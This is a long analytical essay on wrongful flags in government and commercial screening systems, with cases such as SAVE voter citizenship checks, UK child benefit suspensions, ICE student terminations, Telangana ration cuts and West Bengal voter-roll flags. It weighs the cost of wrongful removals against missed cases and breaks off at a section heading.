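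The numbers DHS has announced have needed more correction than the states' own results. In July 2026 DHS claimed to have found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Groves (2026) reports in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that, according to the secretary of state's office, most of them had never been on the voter rolls. They had applied to register, and their applications were still pending. DHS may have been right about their citizenship, but pending applications are weak evidence that noncitizens were on Georgia's rolls.

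Rivas reports in *DHS noncitizen voter claims unravel in Nevada* that Nevada officials said in September that all 185 voters DHS had identified to them as noncitizens were citizens. The administration had also claimed to have found 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls of four states. Joffe-Block and Parks (2026) found in *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* that DHS's later messages to those states indicated the data was preliminary. These lists may not have come from an ordinary SAVE search, so they shouldn't be counted in SAVE's error rate.

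### SAVE as a first screen

SAVE does find noncitizens. Election workers in Denton County had registered the 14 people who had marked that they weren't citizens. Clerks elsewhere in Texas found similar mistakes, and some voters said they had misunderstood a question when getting a driver's license. Christina Adkins, the state's elections director, conceded that SAVE had "some inaccurate information" but said most of its data agreed with the driver's license records, the Texas Tribune reported.

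An election office could in principle have found Denton's 14 by rereading its own registration forms, but nobody was going to reread 18 million of them. SAVE reduced the number to check to 2,724, few enough in most counties for staff to look up one at a time. Travis County, which includes Austin, had 97.

Officials also had few alternatives. Most states ask new voters to swear that they are citizens but don't require documents. Texas tried to find noncitizens with state data in 2019 but abandoned the effort after the method misidentified thousands of citizens, many of them naturalized. Brianna Lennon, the Boone County clerk who found so many errors in SAVE's results, told reporters that she and other clerks would welcome data that correctly identified noncitizens. Richer (2026), who defends the program in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal*, written for the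 libertarian Cato Institute, expects no profound effect on elections and calls the program possibly "a small win for the country's voter rolls".

The old version of SAVE could not confirm the citizenship of most voters, so the Department of Justice argues that the 2025 changes made the system more accurate and left states with fewer people to question. The department calls it "counterintuitive" that a verification system could injure someone by working better.

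That is probably right about any single search, but the number of wrongful flags also depends on how many searches states run. If an office had paid to check 1,000 voters under the old system and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would have flagged 10 citizens. Texas wrongly flagged only 0.003 percent of its voters, but that was at least 578 citizens. The Department of Justice counts 59.7 million voter checks between January 2025 and April 2026. Nearly all of them would have been impractical under the old system, when an official had to enter each person separately with an immigration number.

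How much checking a flag needs depends on what the office plans to do with it. In Texas, the odds that a flagged voter was a noncitizen were at most 2,146 to 578, or 3.7 to 1. At those odds, cancelling a registration on a SAVE flag alone minimizes expected harm only if a wrongful removal is less than 3.7 times as bad as leaving a noncitizen registered. Looking up the voter's license file makes sense for almost any weighting of the two errors. Officials in Potter County cleared three of the nine people on their list this way.

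## Does the same failure appear beyond American voter rolls?

In autumn 2025, the British tax authority stopped child benefit payments to thousands of parents because airline data suggested they had left the country. Most turned out to be eligible. Agencies in the United States and India have made similar mistakes with student records, food rations and voter rolls, and so has an American credit bureau. Software confusing one person with another was the main problem in only two of these five cases.

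### Child benefit in the United Kingdom

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. With some exceptions, parents must live in the UK to qualify, but HMRC had no reliable way to find those who had moved abroad without telling it. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes HMRC's solution. HMRC sent claimants' names, birthdates, addresses and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger data and told HMRC which claimants appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

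Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so the data include people who never board. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* describes a mother whose record showed a flight she had missed because she was in the hospital with sepsis. The data also covered only flights, so someone who flew to France and came back by ferry appeared never to have returned. So did families who flew from Belfast and came home through Dublin and across the land border.

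HMRC knew that the travel data could not settle where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and excluded anyone who still seemed to have a job in the UK. HMRC then suspended payments to 3,656 people and found 61 percent of them ineligible. Because its other child benefit checks had found only 50 percent ineligible, HMRC considered the pilot a success and took the result as support for suspending payments at the start of an enquiry. But the pilot had also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible people.

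For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because the experienced staff weren't available and it judged the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. Operational staff made this decision at a workshop, and no senior official was responsible for the program as a whole. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some parents came under suspicion over an absence that had ended before their child was born.

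| Outcome by April 2026 | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 8,829 | 37% |
| Cleared by the late payroll check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Still open | 628 | 3% |
| Total suspended | 23,794 | 100% |

Precision was therefore between 38 and 41 percent. The National Audit Office's summary of the findings, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, mentions "over 8000" eligible claimants. That number apparently leaves out the 5,327 people who also lost their payments before the payroll check cleared them. Even if HMRC had run that check at the start and removed the same 5,327 people, it would still have suspended payments to 8,829 eligible claimants.

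These figures could be wrong in either direction. Once the problem became public, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had moved away. It also ended payments to people who didn't reply, so some of the 9,010 may have been eligible.

HMRC had predicted that the eligible claimants caught in its enquiries would make up less than 1 percent of all recipients and would face a "small additional administrational burden". The first prediction was correct, since the 14,156 eligible claimants were about 0.2 percent of the 6.9 million recipients, but they were also most of the people whose payments HMRC stopped. HMRC believes that the majority received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Under the least-cost rule, suspending everyone's payments before checking eligibility made sense only if stopping an eligible family's payments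 was less than about two-thirds as bad as paying an ineligible family during the enquiry.

The Detail, an investigative news outlet, exposed the problem among families in Northern Ireland, then worked with *The Guardian* to find hundreds of cases in the rest of the UK. HMRC realized in mid-October that it had to act, because calls from claimants were rising, although complaints about child benefit, which it also tracked, had not increased. HMRC's early count of eligible claimants was much too low. The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown* quotes a letter saying that 3,673 of the 23,794 claimants, or 15 percent, had been confirmed as eligible. That number nearly quadrupled as staff worked through the cases.

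HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, apologized and paid eligible families what it owed them. It had finished 93 percent of the eligible claimants' cases by the end of December, but it could not tell the National Audit Office how long people had waited on average. It paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation and estimated that the rollout had saved £60 million. HMRC restarted the program in March 2026 with the payroll check back at the beginning and ferry and rail data added. Parents now have at least a month to respond before HMRC suspends payments.

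### Foreign students and a crime database

In the spring of 2025, U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) searched for foreign students in the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database. The American Institute of Physics's *Student Criminal Alien Initiative* reports that the search produced about 16,000 records, of which about 6,400 remained after false matches were discarded. So about 60 percent of the initial records matched the wrong person, but ICE removed them before acting.

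The larger problem was that ICE treated each remaining hit as a failure to comply with the terms of the student's visa. The database includes people whom police arrested but prosecutors never charged, as well as missing persons and victims of crime. An official estimated that the government terminated about 5,500 student records between January and early May. In all of 2024, it had terminated about six on its own initiative.

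Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer science graduate from India, lost her status over a shoplifting charge that a Texas court had dismissed in 2023. Her entry in the database included the word "DISMISSED." Under the regulation, a student fails to maintain status because of a crime only if convicted of a violent offense that can carry more than a year in prison. Her university told her about the termination the next day, and ICE gave her no chance to respond. In March 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Bushireddy v. Lyons* that the termination was arbitrary and capricious.

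The government's defense resembled the one it later made for SAVE. Andre Watson, an ICE official, testified that a termination was a "red flag" that prompted universities to check whether a student still met the visa's terms. Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025) reports that Judge Ana Reyes, who heard a similar case, pointed out that ICE could simply have contacted the universities. The government also argued that the termination did not change Bushireddy's legal status. Sooknanan rejected this, partly because the Department of Homeland Security, on its own website, told students in that position to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately.

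Watson said his staff had reviewed the cases one by one. But when Reyes asked at the *Patel v. Lyons evidentiary hearing* (2025) whether the initiative was in writing anywhere, he answered, "No, ma'am." The administrative record in Bushireddy's case consisted of a few emails and several pages of a redacted spreadsheet.

No one has published a count of how many of the 5,500 terminations were wrong. ICE restored all the records after judges around the country began issuing emergency orders, but it did so without checking each case, so the restorations don't give an error rate. They also didn't undo all the harm, because ICE had passed its lists to the State Department, which revoked thousands of visas and apparently did not restore them. Students with a restored record but no visa can stay in the country, but if they leave, for example to visit a sick relative, they need a new visa to return.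 Sooknanan added that many more stories were surely untold, because only students who could afford a lawsuit had brought one.

### Food rations in Telangana

Bismillah Bee, now a widow, peels garlic for a living in Hyderabad, India. In 2021 the state of Telangana rejected her application for subsidized food because its records showed that her husband owned a car. Her husband, Syed Ali, was a rickshaw puller dying of mouth cancer, and the state had confused him with the car's owner, Syed Hyder Ali.

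The match came from Samagra Vedika, software that uses entity resolution to combine as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. If the software found a car, a government job or a business belonging to anyone in a family, it marked the family as ineligible. Officials could overrule it, but they had to give reasons and evidence. *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an Al Jazeera investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, found that officials often upheld the software's decision even when the family had proof that it was wrong. Bee traced the car's real owner with help from a local charity. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but then turned her down again, wrongly saying that her family earned too much.

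Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected about 142,000 new applications, without notice. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of these, because the state began using it for food rations only in 2016.

In April 2022, the Supreme Court of India ordered Telangana to check all the cancelled ration cards in the field (*S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*). According to The Siasat Daily's *Supreme Court expresses displeasure over Telangana govt's cancelling 19 lakh ration cards*, the state's lawyer told the court that a "system check" had preceded the cancellations. Justice B.R. Gavai replied that this amounted to a computer deciding whose card was bogus, and compared the procedure to holding a trial after the conviction.

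The state received 491,899 applications for rechecking. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5 percent. The data don't support Al Jazeera's conclusion that at least 7.5 percent of all the cancelled cards had been wrongly cancelled. People who apply for a recheck are probably more likely than others to be eligible, which would make that figure too high. But officials who trusted the software may have turned down eligible families again, as happened to Bee. The approved cards are 0.8 percent of all those cancelled, and nobody knows how many of the families who never applied were eligible.

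The state said that the software attached a house or vehicle to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases, and that it had corrected most of those errors. Jayesh Ranjan, the official responsible for information technology, argued that the old system of home visits was opaque and led to corruption. That may be true, but the new system was hard to examine too, because the state refused to release the source code. It said the company that developed the software had rights over the code. David Nolan of Amnesty International also pointed to a financial incentive. A government that buys such software has to find enough fraud to justify the cost, so it has a reason to accept more false matches.

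### "Logical discrepancies" in West Bengal

In late 2025 the Election Commission of India began re-registering voters in twelve states. Voters could stay on the roll without submitting documents if they showed that they or a relative had been on a roll from about twenty years earlier. The commission digitized the old paper rolls and used software to look for implausible family links, which it called "logical discrepancies". In West Bengal most of the old rolls were in Bangla. According to *ECI misled the SC on SIR in West Bengal*, by The Reporters' Collective, the commission translated them into English with software it had not tested, then compared the names.

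The software flagged a voter if a relative's name didn't match the old roll, if the voter's own name seemed to belong to the other sex, or if a grandparent was less than 40 years older than the voter. It also flagged voters when more than six people claimed the same ancestor, a limit that a grandmother with three children and four adult grandchildren would exceed. Accounts differ on the age gap allowed between a parent and a voter. The Reporters' Collective's *ECI's software branded 3.66 crore voters as suspects* gives a range of 15 to 45 years, while The Pioneer's *SC directs EC to display names on logical discrepancies list in WB* gives an upper limit of 50.

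By mid-December, the software had flagged 13.1 million people in West Bengal, or 17 percent of the state's voters, and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, or 41 percent. A senior election official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody knew whether the digitized rolls were 95 percent accurate or 60 percent. The commission had already stopped using software to look for duplicate voters in the state of Bihar because, as it told the Supreme Court, many of the suspected duplicates were not duplicates.

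The commission defended the new checks by citing entries that could not be true. CDJ Legal News' *West Bengal SIR shows ‘logical discrepancies’ that defy scientific possibilities* (2026) reports that two electors appeared to have more than 200 children each. Such an entry is certainly wrong, but it doesn't show which voters, if any, gave false information. A badly scanned roll or a common name could also link many families to one person.

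Flagged voters in West Bengal received notices and had to defend their registrations. Roy (2026), in *Can't Interfere with Poll Results*, reports that the Supreme Court proposed that serving and former judicial officers decide the pending cases, and that by April 2026 the commission had told the court these officers had rejected 47 percent. If they accepted the rest, about half of the flags that reached them were wrong. The share of wrong flags among all 13.1 million was probably higher, because the commission had already dropped millions of them.

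Voters who lost could appeal to special tribunals, but the tribunals were far too slow. By 7 August 2026 they had decided 82,782 of 3.8 million appeals. *Only 2% of 38 lakh appeals against exclusion decided so far* (Chatterjee) reports that 91 percent of the decisions put the voter on the roll, too late for the state election that year. The commission later told the court that only 2.2 million of the appeals came from excluded voters, while 1.6 million challenged someone else's inclusion, according to *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters* (Jain, 2026). The 91 percent may therefore include voters who were on the roll all along and survived a challenge. The appeals may also involve people removed for reasons other than a logical discrepancy, so the 91 percent can't be taken as an error rate.

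At the pace of those first months, the tribunals would need about a decade to hear just the excluded voters' appeals. *Defer Appeals Against Inclusions, Prioritise Appeals Filed By Deleted Voters* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court told them to hear these appeals first and postpone challenges to other people's inclusion. The court also ordered more tribunals.

### TransUnion and the alerts nobody saw

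TransUnion, one of the three large American credit bureaus, sold an alert that warned businesses if a customer's name appeared on the Treasury Department's list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. It compared only first and last names. It didn't require a shared birthdate, which Robert Hayes and the prisoner had. Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert when a car dealership refused to sell to him, and he sued on behalf of thousands of people with similar alerts in their files.

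In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court let only some of the people with false alerts recover damages. The Constitution requires a person suing in federal court to have suffered a concrete harm, and the court held that a company's violation of a statute is not enough by itself. The court compared a false alert to defamation, a traditional kind of harm that requires a false statement to reach somebody else. People whose alerts TransUnion had sent to a business met that test. Most of the group did not, because their alerts had stayed in the company's files during the period at issue, which the court likened to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer.

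The plaintiffs replied that TransUnion could have sent out any of those files at any time. The court answered that a risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent it, but not damages if the harm never happened and the risk itself hurt nobody. It noted a lack of evidence that most of these people knew about the alerts. The dissenting justices thought that Congress had given every consumer a right to an accurate file, and that a company whose business is selling credit reports was quite likely to sell these.

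A class action is one of the few ways people can get a remedy when they don't know a company has wronged them, because one person who finds out can sue for everyone. After *Ramirez*, a class action for damages in federal court can't include people whose false flags haven't yet caused harm. A company's exposure to such damages therefore depends on the errors it has sent out, which gives it less financial reason to look for errors it hasn't. Regulators and some state courts can still act. The decision also doesn't stop someone like Bushireddy from suing, because ICE had acted on her flag.

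### Causes, contact and discovery

| Case | Main cause of the wrongful flags | Did action come before contact? | Who exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK child benefit | Incomplete travel records | Yes | Claimants and journalists |
| US student records | A bad rule | Yes | Students and their lawyers |
| Telangana food rations | False matches | Yes | Families, an activist and journalists |
| West Bengal voter roll | Missed matches and bad rules | No, but appeals came too late | Journalists and election officials |
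| TransUnion alerts | False matches | Yes | A customer at a car dealership |

False matches were the main one of the four causes of wrongful flags only in Telangana and at TransUnion, where comparing another identifier would have prevented many of the errors. The British travel records most resemble the outdated records behind SAVE's mistakes, because they often belonged to the right person but lacked the journey home. ICE removed false matches, but then acted as if confirming a student's identity also confirmed a violation.

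In four of the five cases, the operator acted first and left the person to object afterwards, as Michigan's unemployment agency did with its fraud software (discussed later). Outsiders exposed the errors in all five, but the cases come from lawsuits, audits and news investigations, which would rarely involve an agency that found and fixed its own mistake early. The table therefore can't show how often operators catch their own errors.

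Some errors also took much longer to expose than others. HMRC's mistake became public within about two months, partly because a group of families in Northern Ireland had all come home through Dublin and could compare their experiences. Bismillah Bee lost her food card in 2016 and was still waiting for a new one in January 2024.

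## How much worse is a wrongful removal than a missed one?

HMRC could eventually pay eligible families the child benefit it had stopped, but an election office that restores a voter's registration in December can't return the vote they would have cast in November. The harm from a wrongful removal therefore depends on what the system takes away and how soon someone can give it back. The least-cost formula uses the ratio of the two error costs to set a threshold, so that ratio must be determined separately.

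### Blackstone's ten to one

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Matthew Hale, a judge of the previous century, had said five, and Benjamin Franklin later said a hundred. None of them calculated his number, but an office that used these numbers as cost ratios would act only when it was at least 83 percent sure under Hale's, 91 percent under Blackstone's, and 99 percent under Franklin's.

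Some people read Blackstone's ratio as a limit on errors, under which at least ten guilty people must go free for each innocent person punished. That is a different rule, because the number of errors also depends on the base rate. In the invented search of 5 million voters, the software missed 100 disqualified people and wrongly flagged 2,000 eligible ones. The limit would allow at most 10 wrongful removals, and a state that acted on every flag would make 200 times that many.

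The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that when courts free guilty people to protect innocent defendants, they expose other innocent people to further crimes. The legal scholar Daniel Epps argued in 2015 that this practice can even hurt innocent defendants, because it gives the public less reason to believe that an acquitted person is innocent. Laudan's objection also applies to voter rolls. An ineligible person who votes can offset a stranger's lawful vote, so wrongful and missed removals can both harm third parties.

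Losing a registration does much less harm than going to prison, but leaving an ineligible voter on the roll also does much less harm than freeing a murderer, so the ratio could still be ten. But a defendant gets a lawyer and a trial before the verdict, whereas Robert Hayes got a letter while he was working away from home.

### Mathews v. Eldridge

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out a test for how much procedure the government owes people before it takes something from them. Courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the government's interest, including the cost of the added procedure. The Court ruled that George Eldridge had not been entitled to a hearing before he lost his Social Security disability benefits.

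In arithmetic terms, a safeguard is worth adding if

reduction in the chance of error × the person's loss > cost of the safeguard.

Suppose Texas had searched its driver's license files for each of the 2,724 voters SAVE flagged, at $10 a search, for a total of $27,240. If the searches had cleared only half of the 578 known citizens among those voters, the state would have paid about $94 for each citizen it spared a demand for proof of citizenship.

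The parties in *Mathews* disagreed about the error rate, much as people now disagree about SAVE's. Officials had reversed 3.3 percent of all decisions but 58.6 percent of those appealed at a late stage. An election office deciding whether to check its flags should use the share of flags that are wrong.

The Court also relied on the fact that Eldridge would receive back payments if he later won. The dissenting justices replied that he had already lost his home to foreclosure and that his family was sleeping in one bed. A wrongly removed voter has no equivalent of back payments.

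*Mathews* doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw complained in 1976 that the case's three factors were "in search of a theory of value". For election laws, courts usually apply a different balancing test, which *A Statutory Right to Vote* (2026) traces to two Supreme Court cases, *Anderson* and *Burdick*. Judges compare the burden on voters with the state's interests, again without fixed weights, and examine a law more strictly if the burden is heavy.

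### What people would pay or accept

Economists often measure a loss by asking how much money people would accept in exchange. In a 2007 survey at New York University, a fifth of the students said they would give up their vote in the next election for an iPod Touch, which then cost $299 or more. Half said they would give up voting for life for $1 million. If a student has about 30 federal elections ahead, that is about $33,000 an election, more than a hundred times the price of the cheapest iPod Touch. Students at one university don't represent all voters, but answers this far apart suggest that such surveys do little to narrow estimates of how much worse a wrongful removal is than a missed one.

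Estimates of the harm also depend on whether people are asked what they would pay or what they would accept. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that people demanded, on average, about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The amount people would accept is the better measure for a wrongful removal, because the registration is already theirs. The amount they would pay also depends on their income. Bismillah Bee could have paid very little to keep her food card, though she needed the food more than a richer person would.

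Even if we had a reliable monetary value for a vote, calculating the ratio would also require estimating the harm from leaving an ineligible person on the list.

### Building the ratio from its parts

An office can estimate much of the ratio between the two harms instead of choosing it. Losing a lawful vote and counting an unlawful one can each shift the margin by one vote, so they matter equally to who wins. If they are equally bad overall, the harm of a wrongful removal is the chance that the person would have voted, multiplied by the chance that nobody restores the registration in time. The harm of a missed removal is the chance that the ineligible person votes.

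Suppose that 60 percent of wrongly removed people would have voted. For missed removals, Iowa's secretary of state reported in 2025 that 35 of the 277 confirmed noncitizens who had been on the state's roll, or 13 percent, had cast ballots that counted in the 2024 election. The table uses both percentages, and in its last two columns a lost lawful vote counts as ten times as bad as an unlawful one, following Blackstone.

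| Wrongly removed people not restored in time | Cost ratio, votes weighted equally | Threshold | Cost ratio, lawful vote weighted tenfold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 32% | 5 | 83% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 70% | 24 | 96% |
| 100% | 4.7 | 83% | 47 | 98% |

SAVE's flags in Texas were right at most 79 percent of the time. With wrongful and missed removals weighted equally, cancelling registrations on those flags alone could be better than doing nothing if officials restored half the wrongly removed citizens before the election, but not if they restored none. With Blackstone's weight, it would be worse than doing nothing in every row.

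The disagreement is partly factual, about how many people get their registrations back in time, and partly moral. People who favor a higher weight for wrongful removals can argue that the state takes the citizen's vote and that the whole loss falls on one blameless person, whereas an unlawful vote slightly dilutes millions of others. People who favor equal weights can answer that the state is responsible for both errors and that both votes count the same.

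The harm from a missed case varies even more between searches. In the Crosscheck data from Iowa, only 7 of 25,987 people with two registrations had voted twice. If half of the wrongly removed people were restored in time, a wrongful removal in that search would be about 1,100 times as harmful as a missed case with equal weights, compared with 2.4 times in a search for noncitizens. A threshold that suits a search for noncitizens could therefore be far too low for a search for duplicates.

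The table omits some harms from both kinds of error. Even citizens who stay registered may spend time and money proving their status. A noncitizen who votes, perhaps after a clerk registered them by mistake, commits a crime and risks deportation.

### League of Women Voters v. DHS

Judges had to compare these harms in a lawsuit over the expanded SAVE program. The League of Women Voters and the privacy group EPIC sued in September 2025. Judge Sooknanan, who later ruled for Bushireddy, at first refused to block the program because the plaintiffs hadn't shown irreparable harm.

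On 22 June 2026 she ruled for them. According to the Department of Justice's summary, she found that League members faced injuries because states might demand proof of citizenship or cancel registrations, the agencies had shared private records, and a failed check could damage someone's reputation. She held that DHS had no authority for the new system, that it violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and that the agencies had adopted it arbitrarily. Her order set the system aside nationwide.

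The government asked for a stay, which would have suspended her order during the appeal. On 4 September, a D.C. Circuit panel refused by two votes to one in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), mainly because the government had raised its central arguments about the Social Security Act too late.

But the majority also wrote that nothing at that stage necessarily called for placing the risk of error on eligible citizens rather than on states that would temporarily lose the new features. States had maintained their rolls for decades without those features, and the old SAVE was still available.

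Judge Gregory Katsas, dissenting, thought the other side should bear the risk. Federal law requires states to keep accurate rolls, and he asked how they could do so without reliable information about citizenship. He also thought it unfair to make the states suffer for mistakes the federal government made in court. Citizens with outdated records, he wrote, "will not lose the right to vote" but "will simply have to provide proof of citizenship". He pointed out that the record contained no evidence of significant harm to the plaintiffs' members between November 2025 and June 2026, while the expanded system was running.

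On 25 September the Supreme Court granted the stay in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). In an unsigned opinion, the Court accepted that having to prove one's citizenship is a real injury, so the League could probably sue. But it held that a 1996 immigration law probably authorizes the data sharing. It reasoned that the government would suffer irreparable harm without a stay because it has a duty to answer states' requests and could not use "the program it believes is best suited to the task". According to the Court's docket, the stay lasts until the appeals are over, so the ruling doesn't finally settle whether the system is lawful.

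Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan. In *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*, Stella quotes her as writing that "burdening or disenfranchising even a few lawful voters" does more harm than the stay would prevent. Jackson accused the majority of looking at only "one side of the scale". The article appeared in Democracy Docket, a news site whose founder, Marc Elias, represented Senate Democrats in the case.

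She called the harm to the government "nonexistent" because she thought it likely had no authority to run the program, and any harm outweighs none. Her comparison therefore doesn't show how much worse a wrongful removal is than a missed one when the search is lawful. The majority's reasoning doesn't either, because the harm it described would be the same whether the program found ten noncitizens or ten thousand.

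### Are the claims as large as the numbers?

The case for accepting more wrongful removals starts from the damage an unlawful vote does. Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, Virginia asked the Supreme Court to let it keep about 1,600 people off its rolls. Roll Call's *Supreme Court halts order for Virginia to restore voter registrations* (2024) reports that the state argued restoring them would likely lead noncitizens to think they could vote, and that voting by noncitizens, which is a crime, "will cancel the franchise of eligible voters". The federal government answered that Virginia had conceded that it also removed eligible citizens.

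Virginia was right that an unlawful vote can cancel a lawful one. An unlawful vote is also as hard to undo as a lost vote, because ballots are secret and officials can't pick it out of the count.

A wrongful removal can change an election's margin by as much as a missed one. At most 2,146 of the people SAVE flagged in Texas were noncitizens. If 13 percent of them voted, as in Iowa, they would cast about 270 unlawful votes. If Texas removed everyone SAVE had flagged and restored half the citizens in time to vote, about 170 citizens who would have voted could not. On these assumptions, mass removal would prevent more unlawful votes than lawful ones, and it would do more harm than good only if losing a lawful vote is more than about 1.6 times as bad as allowing an unlawful one.

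That comparison supports Virginia's side only if the alternative is to do nothing. Texas could have found many of the same noncitizens, with fewer wrongful removals, by searching its license files and then writing to the remaining voters. The damage from unlawful votes is a good reason to look for noncitizens, but it doesn't justify skipping that search.

Some opponents of these searches understate the problem. The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Supreme Court's Midterm Chaos Is Voter Suppression* cites an analysis that found only 89 alleged cases of noncitizen voting since 2000 in data from the conservative Heritage Foundation. Iowa alone found 35 noncitizen votes in one election, so 89 can't be close to a full count, and missed cases can go unnoticed too.

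Katsas's argument from the states' legal duty is correct but incomplete. The provision he cites also requires safeguards against removing eligible voters in error. A roll that omits a citizen is inaccurate too, so the duty doesn't determine how a state should weigh one error against the other.

His point about proof of citizenship has more force. A citizen with a passport in a drawer can answer a letter in a few minutes. At the odds in Texas, at most 3.7 noncitizens for every citizen, asking flagged voters for proof makes sense even if each letter does some harm. The trouble comes when the office treats silence as an answer. If *h* is the cost of having to reply, *q* the chance that a citizen doesn't reply in time and *L* the cost of losing the registration, then

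expected cost to a citizen = *h* + *qL*.

Suppose having to reply harms a citizen a hundredth as much as losing the registration, and a fifth of citizens don't reply. Canceling registrations for lack of a reply then causes about 95 percent of the expected harm. Two of the four naturalized Texans in the lawsuit lost their registrations this way, so Katsas was describing only the citizens who reply.

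Proving citizenship is also harder for some people than for others. Under the 2024 fee schedule, USCIS charged citizens $555 to replace a naturalization certificate if they applied on paper. The D.C. Circuit noted that one League member, a naturalized citizen in Virginia, told the court of trying and failing to correct a Social Security record before the November 2025 elections. Katsas's word "simply" understates the difficulty for such a voter.

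The Department of Justice made the largest claims about harm, telling the Supreme Court that the June order "threatens the integrity of upcoming elections" and that the resulting harms "dwarf" any to the plaintiffs. States had been making about 4 million voter checks a month. At the rates in Texas, a three-month pause would have delayed the discovery of at most about 1,400 noncitizens and postponed at least 380 wrongful flags. These figures are rough because other states' rolls differ and some voters may have gone through SAVE more than once.

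Numbers that small could matter in a race as close as Florida's in 2000, but they don't support a general claim that elections were in danger. The appeals court accepted that the pause also slowed checks for commercial driver's licenses and housing benefits.

The effect on the November 2026 election was probably small in both directions, because federal law restricts systematic removals in the last 90 days. Rozsa, in *Expert warns Supreme Court's new ruling to be more harmful*, quotes Jackson's own prediction of "minimal short-term impact". But in Hutzler (2026), *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges*, the law professor Rick Hasen warns that states could still remove people one at a time, and that a few might try mass removals. The Supreme Court also had yet to decide whether Arizona may cancel suspected noncitizens' registrations during those 90 days, with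 arguments scheduled for December.

Any search of millions of people will produce some wrongful removals, so a few of them can't be a reason to stop every search. The total harm depends on how many there are and how they are distributed. If the same group of naturalized citizens has to prove its status after every search, a burden that is light once can become heavy.

### Why operators set the ratio too low

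An office can get this ratio wrong without intending harm. Suppose a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a missed case, but only one wrongly removed person in twenty complains, and the office counts only the removals people complain about. It then calculates a ratio of 0.5 instead of 10. The probability of ineligibility it requires before removing someone falls from 91 percent to 33 percent, so it removes some people who are probably eligible.

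Political leaders tend to press election officials about missed removals. According to the D.C. Circuit, President Trump said in a televised address in July 2026 that he had directed states to remove all ineligible voters "immediately". An official who leaves a noncitizen on the roll has visibly failed to follow that direction.

If each operator leaves the harm from a wrongful removal to the next one, nobody may include it in the decision. The Department of Justice argued that SAVE doesn't disqualify anyone and that any injury to voters "is caused by the States". Texas passed the removals on to its counties, and Denton County's administrator carried them out despite his doubts.

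The appeals court rejected the federal version of this argument because states predictably act on SAVE's results. DHS also had reason to expect errors, since it had warned in its own documents that inaccurate Social Security data could produce "incomplete or false results".

Some officials take wrongful removals seriously. St. Louis refused to change the status of the voters on Missouri's list, and several Florida supervisors ignored their lists in 2000. An elected clerk in a county with many naturalized citizens may fear a wrongful removal more than a missed noncitizen. But a voter's protection then depends on local politics and the clerk's character.

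Publicity and lawsuits can change an operator's behavior, though often late. Hutzler reports that in September 2026 Texas told counties to reinstate registrations they had wrongly removed. Any citizen who lost a registration in late 2025 and got it back that September had already missed the March primary.

Before a search begins, a legislature could set how much worse a wrongful removal is than a missed one, and make the office pay for each wrongful removal. This would bring the office's costs closer to everyone else's. But if the office pays only for the errors somebody discovers, it still has no financial reason to look for the rest.

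## Why do wrongful flags go unreported, and how can they be measured?

An election office that fails to remove a prisoner from the rolls may discover the mistake when his ballot arrives. If the office mistakes Robert Hayes for a prisoner and cancels his registration, no ballot arrives, just as none would if he really were in prison. The cancellation prevents the evidence that could have exposed the mistake. If Hayes also doesn't answer the office's letter, the office will probably count him as a correct match.

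Payment companies have the same difficulty. *SR-Fraud* (2026), which describes a payment-screening system, notes that missed fraud shows up among completed payments, while there is no way to see whether a blocked payment was honest. When Louisiana matched its voter roll with other states' in 2007, the secretary of state's office asked local registrars to double-check the results. According to the MIT Election Lab, the office was concerned that some wrongly matched voters would never get in touch and would lose their registrations.

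Wrongful flags come to light more easily when the flagged person is waiting for money. An honest taxpayer who wants a refund has a strong reason to prove who they are, whereas a voter may not think about their registration until the next election. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2026) reports that the tax agency's identity theft filters selected about 7.5 million returns in 2024 and 2025. Legitimate returns made up 55 percent of those selected in the 2023 processing year and 52 percent in 2024. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the agency, put the share at over 61 percent in 2021. These figures are too low if the agency counts returns as identity theft when honest taxpayers never respond.

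### Selective labels and apple tasting

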